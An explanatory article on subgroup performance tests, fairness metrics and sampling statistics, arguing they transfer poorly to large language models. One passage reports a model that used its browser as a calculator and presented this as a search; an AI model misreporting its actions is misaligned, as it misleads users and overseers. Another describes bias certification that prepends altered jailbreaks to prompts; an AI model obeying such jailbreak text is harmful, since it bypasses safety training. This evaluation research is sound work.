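# Why subgroup performance tests do not carry over to large language models, and what can replace them

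## How a subgroup performance test works

A subgroup performance test measures how well a computer system works for different groups of people and compares the results. A subgroup is a part of the population that shares one or more attributes, such as sex, age, race or language. Researchers also call the test disaggregated evaluation, because it breaks down a single overall score by group. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) explains that a high overall score can hide a system's failure for one group. For example, if 90 of 100 test cases come from group A and 10 from group B, a system that gets every A case right and every B case wrong is still 90% accurate overall.

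The method was developed for systems with narrow tasks. Barocas and colleagues cite findings that five commercial speech-recognition systems made far more word errors for Black speakers than for white ones, and that a program for selecting patients for extra care gave different risk scores to Black and white patients in comparable health. Many people now want the same kind of evidence about large language models, the text-writing programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The method does not carry over easily to these models, and the reasons are much easier to see after looking at a complete, working test.

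### The test on a simple classifier

Suppose a hospital wants to check a screening tool, software that labels a scan either "refer" or "clear". The hospital must first choose the groups. This takes judgment because race and gender are social categories. The hospital must decide whether to ask patients, rely on official records or infer membership from appearance, and inference introduces its own errors.

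Next the hospital collects labelled cases, which are scans of patients whose biopsy or later follow-up has already shown whether they had the disease. That answer, established independently of the tool, is the ground truth. The scans should come from patients, and preferably clinics, that played no part in training the tool. Otherwise the scores come out too high, as Petrick, Chen and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warn in *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* (2023). The FDA reviews medical devices before sale.

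Suppose the hospital gathers 1,000 cases per group, runs the tool on all of them, and counts the true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives in each group. These four counts make up the group's confusion matrix. The numbers here are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, tool says "refer" (true positive) | 160 | 65 |
| Ill, tool says "clear" (false negative) | 40 | 35 |
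| Healthy, tool says "refer" (false positive) | 80 | 45 |
| Healthy, tool says "clear" (true negative) | 720 | 855 |

Every rate in the rest of the test is a ratio of these counts. The last column below shows what would happen if the developer adjusted the tool to refer more people in group B, so that it caught 80 of the 100 ill patients there and wrongly referred 90 of the 900 healthy ones.

| Rate | Group A | Group B | Group B, adjusted |
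|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate (ill ÷ everyone) | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Accuracy (correct ÷ everyone) | 88% | 92% | 89% |
| Selection rate (referred ÷ everyone) | 24% | 11% | 17% |
| False negative rate (missed ÷ ill) | 20% | 35% | 20% |
| False positive rate (wrongly referred ÷ healthy) | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Positive predictive value (ill ÷ referred) | 67% | 59% | 47% |

The original tool is slightly more accurate for group B, but it misses 35% of ill patients in that group, compared with 20% in group A. This difference doesn't show up in overall accuracy because most people in group B are healthy and the tool rarely flags them as ill.

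The last step is to compare the gap with a tolerance, the largest difference that still counts as a pass. If the hospital had set a tolerance of five percentage points for the false negative rate, a gap of 15 points would probably fail. The result is uncertain because only 100 people in the group B sample were ill. The 95% confidence interval around that group's 35% rate runs from about 26% to 44%, and the interval around the gap runs from about 4 to 26 points, which includes gaps small enough to pass. A careful protocol specifies beforehand whether the result depends on the estimate or on the edge of the interval.

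The test must also specify whether the tolerance is a difference or a ratio. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a system with a false negative rate of 1% for women and 10% for non-binary people. The difference is only nine percentage points, but the risk is ten times as high for non-binary people. When there are many groups, the test must also specify what to compare. *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (Solaiman, Talat and colleagues, 2023) lists the ratio of the lowest score to the highest and the score of the worst-off group among the common measures.

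Even when a test finds a reliable gap between groups, it may not show what caused the gap. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested face-recognition systems, it found more false negatives for Asian faces, but noted in its report that the photographs in each pair might have been taken further apart in time for that group.

### Three definitions of fairness

A group fairness metric requires some rate to be equal across groups. Here A is a person's group, Y is their true condition (1 if ill) and Ŷ is the tool's output (1 if "refer").

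Demographic parity requires the selection rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a), to be the same for every group a. The original tool fails because its selection rates are 24% and 11%. It also fails the looser "80% rule" from US legal writing, which flags a selection rate that is 80% or less of the other group's. Here the ratio is 46%. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) raise a strong objection to using demographic parity in cases like this one, which is that even a perfect tool would fail. Such a tool would refer exactly the people who are ill, 20% of group A and 10% of group B. The metric also lets a lender accept qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as the percentages match.

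Their alternative, equalized odds, compares only people with the same true condition. It requires P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) to be equal across groups for both y = 1 and y = 0, which means equal false negative rates and equal false positive rates. A perfect tool passes. The original screening tool fails both requirements, and the adjusted one passes exactly, with a false negative rate of 20% and a false positive rate of 10% in each group. Hardt and colleagues also define a weaker version, equal opportunity, which applies the requirement only to y = 1.

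Calibration applies to tools that output a risk score. Under the definition used in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017), a score is calibrated if people with the same score are ill equally often, whichever group they belong to. The counterpart for a yes/no output is equal positive predictive value, also called predictive parity. The adjustment made the tool worse by that standard. A referral from the adjusted tool means a 67% chance of disease in group A and a 47% chance in group B, so a doctor would have to interpret the same referral differently depending on the patient's group.

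No cleverer adjustment would have avoided this. Chouldechova shows that within any group the base rate p, the positive predictive value (PPV), the false positive rate (FPR) and the false negative rate (FNR) obey one equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For group A, the equation gives an FPR of 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 10%, as in the table. If group B has the same PPV of 67% and the same FNR of 20% but keeps its base rate of 10%, its FPR must fall to 4.4%. So when base rates differ, an imperfect tool cannot have the same PPV, FNR and FPR in both groups.

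This arithmetic was behind a bitter public argument about COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica showed that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Both findings were correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and with base rates that far apart, a score with predictive parity cannot have equal error rates.

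Somebody therefore has to choose the metric, and the choice depends on how the output will be used. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that triggers a second look, equal false positive rates where an error puts a person in detention, and calibration where a physician reads the score and sets one threshold. The evaluator has to know the use to apply any of these suggestions.

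### The test in research and regulation

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) is the historical model for this kind of test. It examined three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, that labelled a face as male or female. Existing photo collections contained few darker-skinned women, so Buolamwini and Gebru assembled their own from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. A dermatologist gave the definitive skin-type labels, and the sex labels came from names, titles and appearance. Overall accuracy ranged from 87.9% to 93.7%, but error rates (which the paper defines as one minus the positive predictive value) were 20.8% to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and never above 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

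They also checked whether poorer photographs from some of the African parliaments could explain the results. On the South African portraits alone, where image quality was consistent, all three programs still did worst on darker-skinned women. They had not decided in advance how large a gap to tolerate, but the gaps were wide enough that they did not need to.

Medical regulators set more formal rules for the test. The US federal regulation *§ 892.2060 Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* (eCFR) covers software that helps radiologists judge whether a lesion looks cancerous. It requires test protocols written in advance and enough cases from each important cohort to estimate performance for that cohort with a confidence interval. The manufacturer must also warn users about subpopulations for whom the device may underperform. The FDA's 2025 draft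 guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends breaking results down by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease severity, geographic site and the equipment that collected the data.

The federal rule sets no numerical limit on the acceptable gap, though. According to Petrick and colleagues, subgroup results are mostly reported on the device's label, and they become critical to the marketing decision when the manufacturer makes a specific claim about a subgroup. So even for medical devices, the test is often a way to disclose results, with no passing score.

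### What the test takes for granted

Whether the subject is a scan or a portrait, the procedure relies on five things:

- A defined population. The hospital knows which patients it screens, so it can collect a sample that resembles them.
- A fixed task. The tool reads one kind of scan for one disease.
- A short list of possible outputs. With "refer" and "clear" there are four boxes to fill, and every result belongs in exactly one.
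- A known correct answer for each case. Barocas and colleagues concede that their own guide assumes this, and that if the labels are wrong in ways nobody can trace, the results mean nothing however careful the design.
- A tolerance, so that a gap leads to a decision.

These are the five boundaries of the test. *Gender Shades* had four of them and worked without the fifth. A chatbot that answers whatever anybody types has none of them, and each missing boundary causes a different kind of problem.

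### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are short words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a text, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats this until it picks a stop marker or reaches a length limit. The input is called the prompt, and the output is called the completion.

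The software usually picks each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. Suppose someone asks whether a week of headaches calls for a doctor, and the candidates for the first token are "Yes" at 60%, "Probably" at 30% and "Not" at 10%. A temperature of 1 leaves these probabilities unchanged. At 0.5 they become 78%, 20% and 2%, and at 2 they become about 47%, 33% and 19%. At a temperature of 0, the software always takes the most probable token, here "Yes".

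Each later token depends on all the earlier ones, so a reply that opens with "Not" will probably go on to give different advice from one that opens with "Yes". That is why the same prompt can produce different answers. The screening tool returns the same word every time it reads the same scan, so the hospital needed only one run per case. One run of a language model is a single draw from a distribution of possible replies, so an evaluator has to run the same prompt repeatedly to estimate that distribution.

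Four terms help in describing tests of such models:

- The output space is the set of all outputs a system can produce for an input: two words for the screening tool, every text up to the length limit for a chatbot.
- The prompt distribution is the inputs a test draws from, together with how often each kind occurs.
- The scorer is the person, formula or model that turns an output into a number or a label.
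- A counterfactual pair is two prompts that are identical except for a cue to group membership, such as a name.

### Where the test still works

A subgroup performance test is still possible if the questions are closed. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) describes an early and very large example, a benchmark run on 30 models. One question is which term describes the body's ability to maintain its normal state, with four choices that include "homeostasis". The model can return little more than a letter, because the temperature is 0 and the output is limited to one token. This shrinks the output space to something like the hospital's. There is one right answer, and the scorer only has to compare two characters.

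Liang and colleagues could report accuracy by group where the test items had group labels. In one dataset, CivilComments, the model must classify online comments as toxic or not, and each comment is labeled with the groups it mentions. OPT, a 175-billion-parameter model from Meta, scored 51.3% on comments mentioning Black people and 50.8% on comments mentioning white people. That half-point gap would fall within almost any tolerance, but the model was only about as accurate as a coin toss on both groups. The researchers then counted an item as correct only if the model also got it right after small changes such as typos. Accuracy fell to 8.8% for comments mentioning Black people and 24.3% for those mentioning white people. The models are long out of date, but anyone who looks only at the gap can still miss problems like these.

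The same study found a clearer disparity in how well OPT predicted real tweets. Its predictions were scored against the actual text of the tweets in bits per byte, where lower is better. OPT scored 1.506 on tweets in White English and 2.114 on tweets in African American English, about 40% higher.

Most of the benchmark's datasets had no group labels, so Liang and colleagues built counterfactual versions of existing items. They rewrote Standard American English as African American English or swapped terms that signal race or gender, then checked whether accuracy dropped. They did this for classification, question answering and document retrieval. They left out summarization, where the model writes longer text, because they doubted the measurement would be valid there.

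## What a finite test can establish about unlimited outputs

The hospital's screening tool has two possible outputs, and a chatbot has far more. If a model's vocabulary holds 100,000 tokens and its answer is 200 tokens long (roughly 150 English words), any of the 100,000 tokens can fill each position. That makes 100,000^200, or 10^1000, possible answers, compared with around 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. There are even more possible prompts. In *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025) put the number of possible texts at 10^10,000 for a model that accepts about 2,000 tokens.

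The length limit makes the number of possible outputs finite, but nobody will ever check more than a tiny fraction of them. We can still learn about such a system from a test of a few thousand answers, because the number of possible outputs has almost no effect on how well a sample can estimate a failure rate.

### Why the number of outputs drops out

Estimating how often a model fails is much easier than proving that it never fails, which would require checking every output. Pollsters make similar estimates. A poll of 1,000 voters is about as precise in a country of 300 million people as in a country of 3 million, because the margin of error depends on how many people the pollster asks.

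To do the same with a chatbot, an evaluator needs a distribution of prompts and a scorer that marks each answer 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The evaluator draws a prompt at random, runs the model once and scores the answer. Each trial is like tossing a weighted coin that lands on "failure" with a fixed probability, p. The scorer divides all 10^1000 possible answers into failures and non-failures, and the calculation doesn't depend on how many answers are in each group.

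Suppose n independent trials produce no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that would make a clean run only 5% likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. After 300 clean answers, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%, and after 3,000, that it is below about 0.1%.

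If some answers fail, the evaluator can use the exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval. For k failures in n trials, the lower bound L is the rate at which k or more failures would have a 2.5% chance, and the upper bound U is the rate at which k or fewer would have a 2.5% chance:

Σ (i = k to n) C(n, i) L^i (1 − L)^(n−i) = 0.025

Σ (i = 0 to k) C(n, i) U^i (1 − U)^(n−i) = 0.025

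Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i trials out of n. If k is 0, L is 0. Five failures in 100 answers give an interval from 1.6% to 11.3%, and 50 failures in 1,000 give a narrower interval, from 3.7% to 6.5%.

All of this assumes independent trials, which is easy to get wrong when testing a language model. Running 100 prompts ten times each produces 1,000 answers but only 100 independent draws from the prompt distribution. If failure rates vary between prompts with variance B, and repeated runs of the same prompt vary with average variance W, the average over n prompts with m runs each has variance B/n + W/(nm), so adding runs per prompt shrinks only the second term.

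In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published statistical guidance that relies on this distinction. NIST's announcement of the guidance, *New Report*, separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second. The same could happen with two groups of users, so a gap on one fixed set of prompts may be real for those prompts but unproven for any others.

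NIST also demonstrates a generalized linear mixed model, a regression that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each language model. It needs more assumptions than a simple average, but it can give narrower intervals and separate variation between questions from variation between repeat runs of the same question. In data from 22 language models, the average score was about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on logic puzzles. Scores varied more from one table problem to the next than from one logic puzzle to the next, but repeat runs of the same table problem gave more consistent results. An evaluator with money for more testing should therefore favor new questions for the table problems and repeat runs for the logic puzzles.

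### The price of comparing groups

Bounding one failure rate is cheap. Comparing two is much more expensive. The standard formula for the number of answers needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm when the groups are really the same, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. For failure rates of 5% and 10%, n comes to about 430 graded answers per group.

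That is manageable for two groups. But suppose the evaluator wants to test every combination of 2 sexes, 6 races, 5 age bands and 10 languages, such as Black women over 65 who speak Spanish. There are 2 × 6 × 5 × 10 = 600 of these combinations, called intersectional cells. At 430 answers per cell, the evaluator needs about 258,000 graded answers for one use of the model. If a person takes two minutes to grade an answer, that is 8,600 hours of work, or more than four years for one full-time grader. Detecting smaller gaps requires far more answers. Telling 5% from 6% takes about 8,200 answers per cell, or nearly five million in total.

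Even 258,000 answers are too few, because that figure does not account for multiple comparisons. If the model treats every cell identically and the evaluator compares 599 cells with one reference cell, allowing a 5% false alarm rate for each comparison, about 30 cells will appear to differ by chance. The Bonferroni correction, the crudest remedy, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but it raises the requirement to about 1,250 answers per cell, or 750,000 in total.

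The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is more lenient. For each comparison, the evaluator calculates a p-value, the chance of seeing a gap at least that large if the groups did not differ, and ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. With m comparisons, the procedure finds the highest rank k whose p-value is no more than 5% × k/m and counts the first k gaps as findings. This limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings, but a few will probably get through. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) applied the procedure to its main comparisons of chatbot behavior, labelled the secondary ones exploratory and left them uncorrected. This is reasonable if the evaluator chooses the main comparisons before looking at the results.

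Statisticians have an older way to save on data, which they developed for surveys with few respondents in each district. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, adapt it to AI systems. The method starts with an estimate z from the group's own graded answers, then pulls it towards a prediction r based on all the groups together:

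smoothed estimate = γz + (1 − γ)r, where γ = σ²/(σ² + d)

Here d is the sampling variance of the group's own estimate and σ² is the variance of the true group rates around the prediction. Suppose a small group has an observed failure rate of 20% with a standard error of 6 points, the prediction is 10%, and groups typically differ from their predictions by 3 points. Then γ is 9/(9 + 36) = 0.2, and the smoothed estimate is 12%.

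Kawano and colleagues also use easily obtained predictions of each grade, such as scores from another language model, and correct the predictions' errors using the real grades. They tested the method on 68,371 chatbot responses that users had rated from 1 to 100, split into 63 groups by model and type of conversation. With a tenth of the ratings, the method cut the average width of the 95% intervals from 15 points to 7 in the quarter of groups with the least data. In a separate test on benchmark questions, most of the improvement came from the extra information, such as how earlier models had done on each question, and little came from pooling across groups.

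These groups were types of task and conversation, though, and it's not clear how well the method would work for groups of people. In the example, if the small group's true failure rate is 20%, the smoothed estimate of 12% hides most of the problem the test was meant to find.

Kawano and colleagues also tested a non-random sample, in which responses the user had rejected were about twice as likely to be included. They then analyzed the data as if every response had been equally likely to be included. The bias persisted as the sample grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value well under 95% of the time. Companies that grade only the conversations users complain about have this problem, and grading more of them will not fix it.

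### Failures too rare to sample

Some failures, such as giving detailed instructions for suicide, matter even if they happen once in a million conversations. By the rule of three, showing that a failure is rarer than one in a million takes three million answers without that failure. Repeating the test in 600 cells would take 1.8 billion answers. A service that handles a billion requests a day would produce a one-in-a-million failure about a thousand times daily. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise argues that, because of scale, events nobody observed in development are likely to become prominent after release.

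OpenAI has made the most extensive use of plain random sampling. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last response and had an unreleased model write a new one. Automated graders then counted 20 kinds of misbehavior in the new responses to forecast how often each would occur after release. Once the model was released, the team checked the forecasts by running the same graders on real traffic.

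Williams and colleagues calculated in advance how common a new kind of misbehavior would have to be for their audit of real traffic to detect it. They assumed that the audit would detect any kind that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 sampled responses, and that there were at most ten new kinds to find. To keep the overall chance of missing any of them below 5%, they allowed a 0.5% chance of missing each one. A behavior that appears 20 times on average has about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times, so the threshold was 20 in 700,000, or about 1 in 35,000. For behaviors that the team already knows how to grade, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the lowest detectable rate as about 1 in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in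 a sample of one million.

The forecasts were mostly good, with a median error of a factor of 1.5. But the forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low for one behavior, in which the model used its browser as a calculator and presented this as a search. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live service, which a confidence interval would not reveal. They left out business accounts, programmers' direct access and conversations with attached files, so the rates describe only the remaining traffic. They broke the results down by type of misbehavior but not by user group, which would be hard to do because they had removed identifying information from the conversations.

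Red-teaming, in which testers search for prompts that make a model fail, finds rare failures much faster, but it doesn't measure how common they are because the testers choose unusual prompts. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns against confusing the discovery of a failure with an estimate of its probability.

Two newer methods try to estimate probabilities without sampling millions of answers. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from a small set of test prompts to a much larger one. For each test prompt, they estimate an elicitation probability q, the chance that one sampled answer shows the bad behavior, which can be above zero even if every answer so far has been harmless. They convert q to a score, −ln(−ln q). Among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given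 score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to estimate how risky the worst prompt in the larger set would be. In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. That is a wide margin, and the method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution.

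*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare failures in stages. One such failure is an answer longer than 20,000 tokens. The researchers start with 1,000 random prompts and keep the 100 that produce the longest answers. They make small random changes to these to generate 900 new prompts whose answers are at least as long as the shortest in that group, then repeat the process. Each stage covers a tenth of the probability of the one before. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting, about a third of the prompts in the fourth set produced an answer that long, so the estimated probability was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. This took 3,700 runs, in which simple random sampling would have found about one failure.

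In four comparisons with direct sampling, this method's average estimate fell inside the direct method's confidence interval. But the prompts are random strings of 40 tokens, generated partly from another model's vocabulary, and changing that second model can greatly change the estimate. One Nvidia model had a runaway rate of 54.5% on one set of random prompts and 0.9% on another. Eshra and colleagues conclude that neither figure is the model's own failure rate, because the rate depends on both the model and the prompt distribution.

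### A certificate for bias

Chaudhary and colleagues apply the same statistics to bias between groups. Their method, LLMCert-B, produces a certificate, which is a confidence interval for the probability that a model's answers are unbiased. Each certificate starts from one counterfactual pair, such as two requests to complete a sentence about a profession, one with a man as the subject and one with a woman. The procedure then runs as follows:

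1. Draw a piece of text at random from a chosen distribution and place it in front of both prompts.
2. Run the model on each prompt separately.
3. Give both answers to a bias detector, an automatic scorer that returns 1 for a biased pair and 0 for an unbiased one.
4. Repeat until there are 50 scored pairs, and calculate the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval.

The added text, or prefix, came from one of three distributions. The first consisted of random tokens. The second mixed and altered known jailbreaks, texts written to bypass a model's safety training. The third added small amounts of noise to a jailbreak's internal numerical representation, which is possible only with models whose internals are open. *Lumos* (2025), a later framework for writing such tests, also uses a shared random prefix, paired prompts and a yes-or-no judge.

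The main gender test used 250 sentences about professions. The table gives the average lower and upper bounds over all 250 certificates. For comparison, it also gives the result for the same prompts without a prefix.

| Model | Unbiased, no prefix | Random tokens | Altered jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 92–100% | 22–42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 92–100% | 44–67% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.2% | 92–100% | 60–83% |
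| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 92–100% | 80–96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 93–100% | 92–100% |

The models are old now, but the results show what a certificate can and cannot do. With 50 samples, a perfect record gives an interval from 93% to 100%. Claude's results are about as good as this test allows, yet they are still consistent with bias in up to 7% of pairs. Narrowing that to 1% would take about 370 pairs for every sentence. Multiple comparisons are also a problem, since at 95% confidence as many as a dozen of the 250 certificates could miss the true value.

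The certificate also differs somewhat from a subgroup performance test because it measures how often a pair of answers shows bias without recording which group was treated worse. On one sentence about automation, Mistral's completions disparaged women while GPT-4's disparaged men, and both would simply lower the percentage.

Mistral's row shows how much the result depends on the prompts. The sentences, detector and model were the same in every column, yet the interval fell from 92–100% to 22–42% when the prefix changed. Both intervals can be correct because they cover different prompts. Neither measures how often Mistral would give a biased answer to somebody asking for career advice, since ordinary users don't begin with random tokens or altered jailbreaks. Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that developers substitute prompts from their own applications.

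The detector is the other weak point. Chaudhary and colleagues compared it with the majority view of three human annotators on 490 pairs of answers. When the detector flagged bias, the annotators agreed 93% of the time, but it caught only half of the pairs they considered biased. The interval is exact only for the rate at which the detector flags bias. If the detector generally misses half of biased pairs, a test in which it flags none of 50 pairs rules out bias rates above about 14%, rather than 7%. The detector also counts a pair as unbiased when the model refuses both requests, which happened in several tests of GPT-4, Claude and Llama.

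A chatbot that accepted any question but could answer only "yes" or "no" would have as small an output space as the screening tool. It would still have no definite failure rate until somebody specified the questions and a way to recognize a wrong answer. Eshra and colleagues could measure how often answers ran past 20,000 tokens because they had fixed the prompts and could detect the failure by counting tokens. For a general-purpose chatbot, the lack of these two things is a much bigger obstacle than the lack of a short list of outputs. Its developer cannot know in advance what people will ask, and most free-text answers have no single correct version to check them against.

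## Why a general-purpose model has no fixed population or use to test

The hospital's test grouped patients, who were the people the tool classified and the ones harmed by its mistakes. With a chatbot, it's less obvious whose group matters. If a manager asks for help with a reference for an employee, the answer affects both of them, and the model may also draw on advice that someone else published.

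Researchers who study search engines and recommender systems usually divide the people a system affects into three kinds. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) apply this division to language models in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*. Each kind leads to a different test.

| Whose group | What the test varies | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Users, who ask the question | The user's name, dialect or voice | How good the help is |
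| Subjects, whom the text is about | The person described in the prompt | How the model describes or judges them |
| Producers, whose content the model draws on | The businesses or writers that could supply the answer | Who gets mentioned or visited |

A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, it might rate men's and women's résumés equally for an employer but write weaker résumés for women than for men. The OpenAI study *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) calls fairness to the user "first-person" and fairness to the people being judged "third-person". Most earlier research was about third-person fairness, although people may use chatbots more to write their own résumés than to screen other people's.

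A test of how a model depicts people also needs a target. When a user asks for pictures of chief executives, the target could be half women, or it could be the share of women among real chief executives in the user's country. Anthis and colleagues treat the choice as an open question, and the same set of pictures could pass under one target and fail under the other.

Equal treatment of producers, such as shops and websites, is even harder to test. If a user asks for coffee shops in San Francisco, an evaluator can count how often the model recommends each one. If the user asks how coffee beans are roasted, the model may draw on several websites without sending the user to any of them. The model would then pass a test for equal exposure because every website gets none.

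### No single population

Anthis and colleagues argue that no general-purpose model can be fair across all its uses, even by a single serious metric, and that better measurement would not change this. They start by arguing that such a model has no target population. Courts can check a tool for predicting reoffending against the people in one jurisdiction, but people use language models everywhere and for all sorts of purposes, and the training text is not a database of individuals.

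The point about training text is the weaker part of this argument, because the hospital's test didn't depend on who was in the training data either. A chatbot company can sample its own traffic, as OpenAI did for its forecasts.

A general-purpose model's traffic mixes homework, programming, medical questions and much else, in proportions that change. If medical questions make up 2% of each group's traffic and the groups' failure rates on them differ by 10 percentage points, they add only 0.2 points to the overall gap. Outsiders usually can't see this traffic. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) relies on two public collections of chatbot conversations, WildChat and LMSYS-1M, and warns that they may not represent how people use chatbots now.

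*Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) gives the argument mathematical support. It proves that no single transformation of a dataset can make every classifier later built on it fair. Its simplest result is about demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates across groups. For any classifier that accepts some people and rejects others, there is a population in which those rates are very unequal.

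The hospital's tool can illustrate the proof. If a clinic saw only group A patients whom the tool refers and group B patients whom it clears, the tool's selection rate there would be 100% for group A and 0% for group B.

A similar choice of patients makes the adjusted tool fail equalized odds, which it had passed exactly. This time the clinic sees only ill patients, and the tool catches the disease in everyone from group A and misses it in everyone from group B. The false negative rate is then 0% in group A and 100% in group B, and only a tool that made no errors would be sure to pass however the patients were chosen.

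Lechner and colleagues also consider two tasks involving the same people, such as predicting who will repay a loan and who will make an insurance claim. If the transformed data allow perfect predictions for both tasks, a malicious lender could use the insurance prediction to decide who gets a loan. They prove that such data cannot guarantee equalized odds for every classifier in both tasks unless the tasks have the same answers or the groups have equal base rates in both.

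These proofs are sound, but they support less than Anthis and colleagues need. The populations in the simpler proofs are contrived, because the prover picks the people after seeing how the classifier labels them. The proofs apply as much to the hospital's tool as to a chatbot, yet the hospital can still run a useful test because it knows who its patients are. Lechner and colleagues accept that demographic parity is achievable when the population is fixed and known. The proofs also don't show how large the gaps would be in populations where a chatbot is likely to be used.

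Ordinary changes in population can still alter a fairness result. The adjusted tool referred 24% of group A and 17% of group B only because more of group A was ill. In a clinic where 10% of both groups were ill, the same tool with the same error rates would refer 17% of each group and satisfy demographic parity. A fairness result therefore needs a named population, and the developer of a general-purpose model can't list all the populations that will use it.

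### Attributes that matter in one use and not in another

The information a model should use depends on the task. A lender may have to ignore an applicant's gender, while a doctor may need to know a patient's sex and whether she is pregnant. Anthis and colleagues point out that removing gender from a model altogether would make it worse at many legitimate tasks. They add that developers would have to alter the model with "surgical precision" for each task, and that this is infeasible with current methods.

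The scoring of a difference between groups can reverse from one question to another. Giving men and women different answers about a loan counts against a model, but on some medical questions giving them the same answer would be a mistake. Averaging both kinds of question into one "gap between men and women" produces a number that nobody can interpret.

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, built a benchmark of 16,000 questions to test whether models recognize when groups should be treated differently. One example is the US military draft, which applies only to men. Their tests of ten models showed that this ability is distinct from what other fairness tests measure, and that existing bias-reduction methods may weaken it.

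Newer evidence suggests that models are better at telling these cases apart than their scores indicate. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) proposes that models fall back on equal treatment because it is the simpler rule. In its experiments, across four benchmarks and ten models, results were significantly better when models had to identify the relevant group differences before deciding than when they were asked to decide in one step.

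The claim about surgical precision is also outdated. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) edited models while the models were screening job applicants. They first averaged a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, over prompts about each of two racial or gender groups. The difference between the two averages gave them a direction associated with race or gender. During screening, they shifted the activations along that direction to the midpoint between the groups.

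Before the edit, the gap in interview rates between Black and white applicants reached 11 percentage points in one set of tests on four models. Afterwards, race and gender gaps were typically under 1 point and always below 2.5. The models lost little general ability. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by less than 0.5% for two of the models and by 1% to 3.7% for the Gemma-3 models.

That edit is fairly precise, and an employer could leave the model unedited for everything else. But the employer can do this because it knows the model is screening applicants. A chatbot that gets a résumé from one user and a question about pregnancy from the next has to infer which rule applies each time.

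### Fair parts, unfair whole

Many products combine several models. For example, a chatbot may write the instructions for an image generator or pass its answer through a safety filter. Anthis and colleagues argue that we learn little about the combination from testing each part. They rely on *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018), which proves that components that are fair separately can form an unfair system.

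One of their examples is a web page with room for a single advertisement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an employer bids to show a job advertisement to half of the qualified men and half of the qualified women. A grocery delivery company, choosing independently of the employer, bids for 60% of these women and 20% of these men, and outbids the employer whenever both bid. The job advertisement therefore reaches 40% × 50% = 20% of the women and 80% × 50% = 40% of the men, even though the employer bid for both groups at the same rate.

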